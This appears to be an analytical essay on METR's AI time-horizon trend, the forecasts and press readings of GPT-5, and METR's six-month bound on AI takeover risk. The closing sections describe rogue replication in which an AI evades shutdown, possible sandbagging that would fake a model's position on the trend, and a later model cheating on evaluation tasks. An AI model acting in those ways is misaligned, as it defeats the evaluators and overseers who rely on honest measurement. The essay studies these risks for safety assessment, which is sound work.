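METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Its own task suite was in the middle of the intellectual fields, so its 100-minute horizon and four-month doubling time were not outliers. Computer use was about two years behind but improving at the same rate.

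The comparison supports the trend lines, but it came out before GPT-5 and so cannot show whether later models follow them. METR also warned that the benchmarks may favour fast-moving fields, because researchers tend to build tests where they expect progress soon. The time a task takes a human is not always a good guide to its difficulty for a model. On video questions, the length of the video hardly affected success, and on SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance coding jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it. METR excluded such benchmarks from the main comparison.

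In all these measures, a program can check the answer. Epoch made the same reservation about its own findings, since reinforcement learning works best where checking is easy. METR had found in separate work that AI agents did substantially worse when it scored them holistically instead of by program, and its November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the exponential growth continued on some capabilities, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

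Ramez Naam made a stronger claim the same month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using OpenAI's data on its internal research work, Naam found that the length of task its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. The data come from one company's own records and cover 2026 models on a different kind of work, so they aren't direct evidence about GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. No comparable series of real work exists for 2025.

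## Whether staying on trend was read as a stall or as confirmation

Within a week of GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, people had drawn opposite conclusions from it. Several news outlets took the model as a sign that AI progress was stalling. Others cited METR's time-horizon estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes as evidence that the exponential trend was intact. Some forecasters who had prepared for much faster progress pushed back their estimates of when AI would reach milestones such as automating AI research. These readings differed largely because people had expected different things.

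### What each view predicted for GPT-5

Most forecasts started from o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, which had a horizon of about an hour and a half. If progress had stalled, GPT-5 would have matched o3 or slightly exceeded it. Four months of growth, with the horizon doubling every seven months or every four, would have put it between two and three hours. A jump would have taken it past six hours, which is two doublings from o3.

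| View | Predicted horizon (minutes) | Inside METR's interval of 68–281? | Relative fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 94 | yes | 0.57 |
| Seven-month line | 136 | yes | 1 |
| Four-month line | 179 | yes | 0.77 |
| Jump | 360 or more | no | 0.03 or less |

The last column shows how probable METR's estimate of 138 minutes would be under each view, relative to the best-fitting view. The calculation assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a spread that matches METR's interval.

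Only the jump falls outside the interval, and the estimate would be about 33 times less likely under the jump than under the seven-month line. The other three views are hard to tell apart. The estimate is 1.3 times as likely under the seven-month line as under the four-month line, and 1.8 times as likely as under a wall. Even the seven-month line's small advantage depends on starting from o3, since a projection from Claude 3.7 Sonnet puts GPT-5 on the four-month line.

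The wall is somewhat less plausible than the table suggests, because o3 and GPT-5 attempted the same tasks and so shared part of their error. Results on METR's enlarged suite are much the same. GPT-5's time horizon there is 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480, and o3's is 121. No improvement over o3 is barely inside GPT-5's interval, and two doublings from o3, at 484 minutes, is just outside it.

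People who had expected a jump had good reason to change their minds in August 2025. Those who had expected progress to follow either trend line learned very little, and those who had expected it to stall could still say that the data allowed for that.

### Greenblatt's forecast and his August update

In the weeks before GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave a median forecast of 2.75 hours for its time horizon. He started from o3's hour and a half and doubled it to three hours, because GPT-5 was due about four months after o3 and he was using the trend in which horizons double every four months. He then subtracted a quarter of an hour, citing early reports about GPT-5, a lower result for Claude Opus 4 than he had expected, the speed of the four-month trend itself, and the possibility that METR's suite understated long horizons.

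The announced figure for GPT-5 was 17% below Greenblatt's forecast of 165 minutes. StanislavKrym, writing in the forum thread started by tdko, pointed out that leaving out spurious failures would raise it to 161 minutes. Greenblatt's method also holds up on the enlarged suite, where doubling o3's 121 minutes and reducing the result by the same proportion as in his forecast gives about 222 minutes for GPT-5, compared with a measured 214.

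Greenblatt had thought 2025 might bring unusually fast progress, because AI companies still used relatively little computing power for reinforcement learning and OpenAI might not yet have trained hard on long software tasks. He had also said in advance that a horizon above six hours would support this idea, and that one below the four-month trend would be a strong case against it. He warned that a below-trend result would be harder to recognise, because two-hour and three-hour horizons are difficult to tell apart.

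After the release, in the Redwood Research post on his timelines, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He therefore moved about 10 percentage points out of the years before 2029, five to the four years up to the start of 2033 and five to later or never.

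His forecast was nearly correct, but he still changed his timelines because his 25% had come mostly from scenarios much faster than his median, in which the horizon might already have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5's interval ended below five hours, so he could conclude that those scenarios had not happened without knowing which line the model was on.

The rest of his argument was an extrapolation:

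- He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, faster than the long-run rate but slower than the 135 days he had measured for 2025.
- He thought AI research would start to speed up substantially when models could do month-long tasks 80% of the time. A working month is about 167 hours, or 400 times GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. That is between eight and nine doublings, which take four years at 170 days each.
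- Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would need a doubling every 96 days on average. He gave this a probability of about 25%.
- Even then he expected more than a year to pass before AI automated research engineering, and more time before it automated the whole of AI research.

The 170 days reflected his suspicion that part of the year's growth was a one-off. He wrote that the data were consistent with a single jump at o3 followed by a return to roughly the historical pace. If o3 was exceptional, including it in the doubling-time estimate would overstate how fast later models would improve. The estimates available in August were not enough to test this, because only Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 had longer time horizons than o3, and none had twice o3's.

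Greenblatt also conceded that the year's progress, which was on or somewhat above trend, made it less likely that AI had reached the top of an S-curve shortly after GPT-4. He saw a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033, because the data increased confidence in extrapolating the trend, but he judged that the absence of very fast progress outweighed this. The same measurement was therefore evidence against both very fast progress and a plateau, and only their relative weight was a matter of judgement.

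One reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single model, GPT-5. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have aimed for a cheap model that matched its competitors and kept better ones in development. This is a fair objection to conclusions drawn from GPT-5 alone, but Greenblatt based his update on all of 2025, including several large training runs that had produced no very large jump. He agreed that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model (one trained on large amounts of text before any specialised training), but took this as a sign that OpenAI expected weak returns from pretraining.

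### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, forecast faster progress than Greenblatt did. In it, AI companies develop superhuman coders in 2027, and these coders speed up AI research. The accompanying chart showed METR's 80% horizons with a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

In tdko's thread, β-redex called GPT-5's 80% horizon strong evidence against this curve. The curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon in August was 25 minutes. Closing the gap would have taken more than three doublings in under five months, or one every 45 days. β-redex expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year and saw no way for another model to improve on it eightfold.

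Aaron Staley added that the scenario had also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. It had predicted 85% by the end of August, but the best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. On OSWorld, which tests operating a computer, the scenario had predicted 65% for mid-2025, and the best result in early August was 60%. All these measures were improving, but more slowly than the scenario had assumed.

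Lifland agreed that things were going more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and said that his own median had been later than 2027 when the scenario appeared. He apologised for the chart, whose curve was a simplified version of the team's timelines model, and accepted that people could reasonably judge the team by it. But he argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central trajectory that led to superhuman coders in March 2027. Correcting an error in how the model handled the speed-up of AI research made it fit past data much better and GPT-5 slightly worse.

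His defence is weaker than it may look, because Lifland's comparison included only the model's superexponential trajectories that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. If some of those pass near GPT-5, then GPT-5's result is compatible with an early date. The result does not make an early date likely, because slower trajectories may pass just as close. A single horizon can rule out a curve that should already have been far above it, but it is little evidence for or against curves that bend upwards later.

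This was also the crux of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Greenblatt. Greenblatt gave about a 10 to 15% chance that superexponential growth would double the average pace before models could reliably do month-long tasks, and estimated Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. He thought the many doublings so far still looked like a plain exponential. He also expected people's general skills to matter mainly in tasks of a few months, so any upward bend would come late. GPT-5 could not settle the disagreement, because both expected most of the bend to be still ahead.

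After GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November, Kokotajlo confirmed that events were running somewhat behind the scenario. The new estimate lay between the chart's exponential and superexponential curves. He said his timelines had been longer than 2027 when he published and were now a little longer, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

β-redex was right on the specific claim about 2025. GPT-5.2, released in December, had the year's longest 80% horizon at about 66 minutes in METR's corrected figures, little more than a quarter of the four hours on the chart. β-redex was wrong about GPT-5 being the year's biggest release. Another commenter, bhalstead, had doubted this at the time, guessing from GPT-5's price and speed that it was only about as large as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1.

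### The levelling-off view

Cole Wyeth, another participant in the thread, thought the exponential would soon turn into an S-curve rather than become superexponential. When METR announced Opus 4's result in July, he restated this as a testable prediction that models would fall behind even the slower trend line before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. He acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

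He read each result that summer and autumn as mildly favourable to his view. Opus 4 seemed to him more consistent with the slower trend than the faster one, and he found Gemini 2.5 Pro's short horizon comforting. After Claude Sonnet 4.5, he said that he had predicted the result and that the faster exponential some people expected had not held up. But he called it a single data point and said the next models might soon prove him wrong.

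Sonnet 4.5 was a weak basis for that conclusion. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it fell below the four-month doubling trend but not the seven-month one, which Wyeth had predicted would also fail. Eight weeks later, Anthropic released the larger Opus 4.5, which had more than twice the time horizon.

Another forum commenter had seen signs of a plateau in two earlier series. The horizon of OpenAI's models grew only from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9 for GPT-4o in May 2024, and that of DeepSeek's models from 18 minutes in December 2024 to 31 in May 2025. The OpenAI figures do show a slowdown, with a doubling time of more than 16 months, but DeepSeek's horizon was growing at a rate that doubles it about every six and a half months, slightly faster than the seven-month trend. Small gains in minutes are easy to mistake for a plateau when horizons are short, because the trend measures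 progress in doublings.

The fullest statistical version of the view came in February 2026, with *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). The paper fits METR's 50% horizons with a sigmoid:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the model's release date, σ is the logistic function METR also uses for success rates, and γ is the ceiling the horizon approaches. The curve grows almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point at half the ceiling, and then levels off. The paper's main purpose was to estimate when the inflection comes. Its fit is in-sample, meaning the same few models are used to fit the curve and to judge the fit, and the paper claims no accuracy for future forecasts.

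The paper minimises the mean squared error of the horizon itself, whereas METR fits a line to its logarithm. Under the paper's measure, a half-hour miss counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon is five minutes, as for Opus 4.5, whose horizon is nearly five hours. The few models with the longest horizons therefore largely determine the fit, and their estimates are the least certain. Measuring error in minutes is sensible if minutes are what matter, but it gives little weight to the many doublings before 2024 that made the exponential trend convincing.

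On an S-curve, the inflection point is at half the ceiling, so the horizon can at most double after passing it. If the inflection had come by December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was at about six hours, the ceiling would be no higher than about twelve. The paper is dated 4 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the next day, and METR's corrected estimate for it is about 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 17 hours. METR warns that figures this high are unreliable, so they do not rule out an inflection in late 2025, but they make one hard to defend. An inflection still to come would fit the data.

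Wyeth's prediction fared worse because he had named a trend line and a range. Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the seven-month trend implied a horizon of about 3.1 hours on the enlarged suite. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was almost four times that, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the trend. Models had reached the 8-to-16-hour range without first falling behind the slower seven-month trend.

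### The press after GPT-5's launch

Newspapers and magazines that wrote about a slowdown in August 2025 relied on different evidence. *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, Financial Times, 2025) described users who caught GPT-5 mislabelling a map of the United States, complaints about its changed personality, and disappointing benchmark scores against competitors. The article quoted Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, who said that GPT-5 had been the central icon of building human-level AI by scaling and that it had not worked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the moment to the AI winter of the 1980s, when investors abandoned the field.

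The article also said progress might slow because companies had used up the free text on the internet and training ever larger models took enormous amounts of energy and computing power. Its most substantial evidence about GPT-5 came from Sayash Kapoor at Princeton, whose team had tested leading models on work ranging from scientific research to customer service. They found that GPT-5 was consistently mid-tier, though cheaper and much faster than its rivals. The article did not mention METR's estimate, in which GPT-5 had set a record on long software tasks.

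New Scientist ran a story by Alex Wilkins under a headline saying that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown. Its central comparison was that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller on many benchmarks than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, asked Wilkins which benchmarks he meant, and reported the answer in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025). Wilkins named two:

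| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |

Lovely objected that both tests were nearly saturated. A model that starts at 86% cannot gain another 42 points. The HumanEval gain looks larger when counted in failures, since GPT-4 failed 33% of the problems and GPT-5 under 7%, a fivefold reduction. Gains also looked large on harder tests. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

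Lovely thought time horizons gave a cleaner comparison across several years. The horizon had grown by a somewhat smaller factor from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He granted that this suggested a relative slowdown, although the interval between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was five months shorter. The slowdown disappears after adjusting for time, since the horizon doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI likewise found dramatic gains in both periods on the benchmarks people followed at the time.

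The computer scientist Cal Newport made a more careful case in The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025). Under the same title on his website, he explained that AI companies had found diminishing returns from making models larger and training them on more text. From autumn 2024 they had turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. They could still report progress, but the improvements had become narrower.

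Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that pretraining was delivering less than it used to, but he and Newport differ over what follows. If post-training improves only the skills it targets, a steady trend in software horizons is weak evidence about AI in general, and overall progress could be slowing, as Newport argues, while METR's time horizons keep growing exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many more subjects, did rise more slowly than its trend that summer and autumn. But it has grown faster since 2024 than it did before the change of method Newport describes, whereas a general slowdown should have made it grow more slowly.

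The day after the launch, Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* replied to the slowdown stories. The article acknowledged that its author had first called the model surprisingly incremental, but argued that this was the wrong test because earlier leaps had come from huge increases in computing power. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more pretraining compute, and that GPT-5 had not. If so, Marcus was drawing a conclusion about scaling from a model that had not been scaled up much. This weakens his argument but doesn't establish that a larger model would have done better.

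METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". A week later, *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, in the newsletter Transformer, said it "perfectly fits the exponential trajectory". Both descriptions are defensible, because the model was 44% above the seven-month line when projected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and within 2% of it when projected from o3. Neither Barnes's remark nor the newsletter specified a line, so readers could not tell how strong the confirmation was. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, was equally brief, calling the model "very on-trend" and disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations.

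Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, answered the Financial Times point by point in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. In January 2025, investors had overreacted to a good but ordinary model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he thought the same forces were now working against OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI had botched the launch, with a broken system for routing questions between models and strict usage limits, and that many people had judged GPT-5 by its fast default version instead of its slower reasoning versions. The name had also raised expectations, even though o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the progress since GPT-4.

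Mowshowitz conceded one point to the newspaper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told reporters that chatbots like ChatGPT were not going to get much better. Altman had also said that the underlying models were still improving rapidly, so Mowshowitz took him to mean that casual conversation left little room for improvement. This explains why an ordinary user and a programmer could form opposite impressions of the same model. Someone who asks simple questions already got good answers from GPT-4o and doesn't benefit much from a longer time horizon.

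The newspaper also changed the meaning of a quotation by shortening it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had said it made sense for people to focus on applications of AI, then added that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The original version of the article included only the first remark. After Brundage complained, the Financial Times restored the rest but, according to Lovely, did not note the change.

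Transformer's main concern was the effect on policy. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had written shortly after the launch that predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as human-level AI. Dave Kasten, an AI policy advocate, reported that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Mowshowitz agreed that the false impression was dangerous but doubted that it had changed any decisions yet, since Sacks and his colleagues had already chosen to prioritise the market share of American chips and GPT-5 gave them a new talking point.

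### How the readings fared

The stall reading failed first, at least for software work. The Financial Times had reported that people in Silicon Valley were asking whether this was as good as AI would get. On METR's original suite, the record time horizon rose from 138 minutes for GPT-5 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in 109 days. A stall would have looked plausible for most of that time, since Opus 4.5 arrived only in the last week of November. Time horizons could not confirm or refute the press's other complaints, which were about ChatGPT's personality and its value to casual users.

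Greenblatt's expectation of a 170-day doubling time was more accurate for a few months. The table projects that rate forward from GPT-5's 214-minute horizon on the enlarged suite and compares the results with METR's corrected horizons for later models.

| Model | Days after GPT-5 | Horizon at a 170-day doubling time | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 5.6 h | 4.9 h |
| GPT-5.2 | 126 | 6.0 h | 5.9 h |
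| Claude Opus 4.6 | 182 | 7.5 h | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | about 240 | 9.5 h | about 17 h |

GPT-5's figure predates the correction, which should have changed it little. The forecast was almost exactly right for GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 was below it. The record then rose above the forecast, and the growth from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview implies a doubling time of a little over 100 days. The idea of a one-time jump at o3 also described the record well at first, until mid-November 2025, but from o3 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled about every 115 days.

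The evidence for the faster pace is weaker than the table suggests, because it rests on two Anthropic models with very uncertain estimates. The forecast for Opus 4.6 falls inside the model's interval and is close to the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR estimated without its public tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released a month after Opus 4.6, reached only about 5.7 hours, while a 170-day doubling time predicted about eight.

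Greenblatt nevertheless changed his mind, and explained why in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), also posted on LessWrong on 6 April. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.) He put the probability of AI automating AI research by the end of 2028 (the "start of 2029" in his earlier forecast) at about 30%. That figure used a slightly weaker definition, and he gave perhaps 26% for full automation in the older sense. His estimate had gone from 25% to 15% and back to about 26% over fifteen months.

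One reason was the trend. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had both been well above his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. He now put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, down from the 135 days he had calculated in August. The first published estimates on the enlarged suite, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.2, also give about 107 days. Part of the revision therefore came from METR's new measurements of models he had already considered in August, most of all GPT-5.

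But he said that a couple of models above expectations would not have changed his view much on their own. He was influenced more by what he had seen models do on software tasks that a program can check easily and cheaply and that require few new ideas. Using a scaffold he had written, models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each of two large software projects, although the code was low quality. On a hard AI research task, where progress depended on choosing good ideas, they completed between a few days and a little over a week of human work.

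Greenblatt concluded that the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, when he had expected it to be four times longer. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, it was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. METR's chart can therefore be on trend while the usefulness of models changes much faster or slower, depending on the work. Greenblatt also reported evidence in the other direction, including that models' judgement was poor and improving more slowly than their other skills, and warned that his numbers were unstable. He had moved somewhat towards longer timelines in the week before publishing.

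In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had earlier predicted that by early 2027 models would usually succeed at tasks that take one of a company's research engineers a full working day. Dividing Mythos Preview's 17 hours by that factor of two or three gives roughly 6 to 8.5 hours, so models may have reached that level almost a year early. The conversion is rough and the measurement is unreliable, but the result fits the direction of his update.

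Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their timelines in April 2026, after a year in which the *AI 2027* team had mostly lengthened them. The team's critics in August 2025 had correctly judged that the published curve was too fast for that year. Later data still fell short of the curve's figure for December, but they supported the team's broader expectation of accelerating progress more than GPT-5 had.

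Even people who worked closely with the trend underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. With ten months of the year left, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She reviewed her other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had thought AI had also beaten her forecast about publishing in a top mathematics journal, but that case proved more ambiguous.

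A milder version of the levelling-off view remains. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* accepted the acceleration and put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer scale it up cheaply. Under this forecast, horizons could keep growing exponentially rather than stalling. METR's task suite is nearly saturated, so it may not be able to test the forecast.

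## Using an on-trend result to argue that risk is low

In November 2025, METR reasoned that if GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend, the trend also limited how capable OpenAI's next models could be. It concluded that models OpenAI developed over the following six months would carry a very low risk of an AI takeover, as long as the trend held.

The assessment covered two routes by which AI could become much more dangerous:

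- **Automated AI research.** AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or sets off a runaway rise in capabilities in some other way.
- **Rogue replication.** An AI system acquires money and computing power, holds on to them and evades shutdown, all without human help.

METR thought the overall risk of a takeover was probably low if AI systems could do neither. But a company could reach either point with a model it had not yet released, so beyond testing the released model, METR needed an upper limit on how capable later models would be.

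METR's August report on GPT-5 covered "incremental development", meaning any improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this was circular, since it limited future capabilities by assuming they would not grow much. The November report defined its scope by a period of time instead.

### From the trend to a bound

The calculation had three steps:

1. METR resampled its time-horizon data many times. Each resample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
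2. Within each resample, METR moved the model's date back by 60 days and projected its horizon forward at that resample's growth rate. The shift allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model in-house two months before the release.
3. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one projection in forty exceeded.

The extrapolation gave a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating the same data would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its cautious ceiling.

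These figures were cautious, by a rough calculation. Moving the release date back 60 days puts the starting point at 20 September 2025, 222 days before the end of April. In that time, METR's announced estimate of 162 minutes would grow to about 5.6 hours on the seven-month line and 9.5 hours on the four-month line. Reaching 13 hours 25 minutes would take a doubling every 96 days, and reaching 20 hours would take one every 77 days. The bound therefore allowed for growth faster than the four-month line, or for a starting estimate that was too low.

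### Why METR thought 20 hours was too short to be dangerous

A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time on longer tasks. METR's examples of such tasks included rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, and writing an efficient program for perfect play in ultimate tic-tac-toe. The model's 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

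METR argued that a tenfold speed-up of AI research would need almost complete automation of the engineering, with very little supervision. If reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code takes engineers a share r of the time they would have needed to write it themselves, the speed-up can be at most 1/r. A share of 10% limits it to ten times, and 20% limits it to five. METR expected the share to exceed 10% in at least some areas, because models this unreliable would need checking.

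Rogue replication seemed even further away. An AI system trying to survive on its own would have to sustain complex operations while fraud-prevention teams and the police tried to stop it. Failing at half of its tasks, or even one in five, would seriously handicap it.

Both arguments also relied on the premise that AI agents do better on software benchmarks than in real work. METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. If that premise is right, a 20-hour horizon overstates what a model can do in practice, and an upper bound on the horizon overstates the danger.

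### The developer trial behind the premise

METR's best evidence for the gap was a randomised trial of AI coding tools, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) described in full in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

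Each programmer listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Fixing the tasks in advance prevented AI from inflating the results by producing longer code or splitting tasks into smaller pieces. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

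Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour at the time, so the trial shows that a model with a respectable horizon does not necessarily make people faster. But part of the gap between horizon and speedup comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time newcomers take, and in Kwa and colleagues' test newcomers needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so an hour-long horizon corresponds to only about 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work.

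Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to large, mature projects and programmers who knew them well, so they warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a smaller test that points to another cause. An AI agent working alone on some of the trial's tasks often wrote code that passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. METR's time horizons rely mainly on automatic scoring, which would count such code as a success.

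### Newer evidence on the gap

The slowdown had probably disappeared by early 2026. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up experiment with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
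| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero effect, but METR thought the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided work that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people. METR called the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

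Self-reports suggest a bigger change. In a survey of 349 technical workers, summarised on METR's *Featured Research* page, the median respondent estimated a change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. In the results from METR (2026), the median self-reported speed-up was threefold. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the trial's participants had misjudged their own speed.

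So the premise was much stronger in early 2025 than a year later. But METR's conclusion doesn't depend on AI being useless, and even a threefold speed-up, taken at face value, is far below tenfold.

A speed-up of less than ten times could still matter. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk from automated research. METR criticized Anthropic for, among other things, overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The same criticism applies, to a lesser degree, to a threshold of ten. If AI made researchers three times as fast, capabilities might improve faster than the past trend, in which case the six-month bound would be too low even though no one had crossed the threshold.

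METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, citing later evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that it had automated any key field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

### What the six-month bound assumed

The 97.5th percentile covers uncertainty about past growth and about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, but not the chance that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend. METR said it could not rule out such a break, and its conclusion was conditional on none occurring.

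The trend was fitted to several years of data, but METR had also been making projections from it for only about eight months. That is too short a time to show how often trends like this break.

The other main weakness was that METR relied on OpenAI's word for facts it could not check. Before the release it sent OpenAI a list of questions, and OpenAI assured it, among other things, that:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities in the model.
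- The model's training had put no direct pressure on it to hide misaligned reasoning.
- OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling. METR had chosen the 60-day shift before receiving this information. It said the information made it more confident in the ceiling, but readers cannot judge that part of the argument.

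These assurances mattered because a model that deliberately underperformed would make the starting point too low. METR examined 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible and found no sign of this, though it called its evidence weak. It was also reassured that the results matched its expectations. That is reasonable but partly circular, since a successful deception would have faked the model's position on the trend.

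METR disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR said it had changed none of its conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

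### How the bound compares with later models

METR calculated the bound on its original task suite but measured the later models on the enlarged one, which tends to give longer horizons. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from the announced 162 minutes to 237 minutes on the enlarged suite. Raising the bound by the same proportion gives about 19.6 hours. The table compares METR's later estimates with both the original and the raised bound.

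| Model | Released | 50% horizon | % of original bound (13 h 25 min) | % of adjusted bound (19.6 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 44 | 30 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6.5 h* | 48 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h | 42 | 29 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 89 | 61 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | about 17 h | 127 | 87 |

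*As first published, before METR's March 2026 correction, which shortened GPT-5.2's horizon by about a tenth.

The bound held for the OpenAI models that METR measured, none of which reached half of even the unadjusted figure. OpenAI's time horizons hardly changed from December to March, so growth was also slower than the four-month trend.

This success covers only public models that have an estimate, but the bound was meant to cover unreleased models too. In May 2026 METR listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among recent models that it had not measured. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in late June, could have existed inside OpenAI by late April if METR's 60-day allowance is right. Its standard estimate of 11.3 hours is below the bound. But METR did not consider that figure robust, and the estimates were far above 20 hours when attempts in which the model cheated were excluded or counted as successes.

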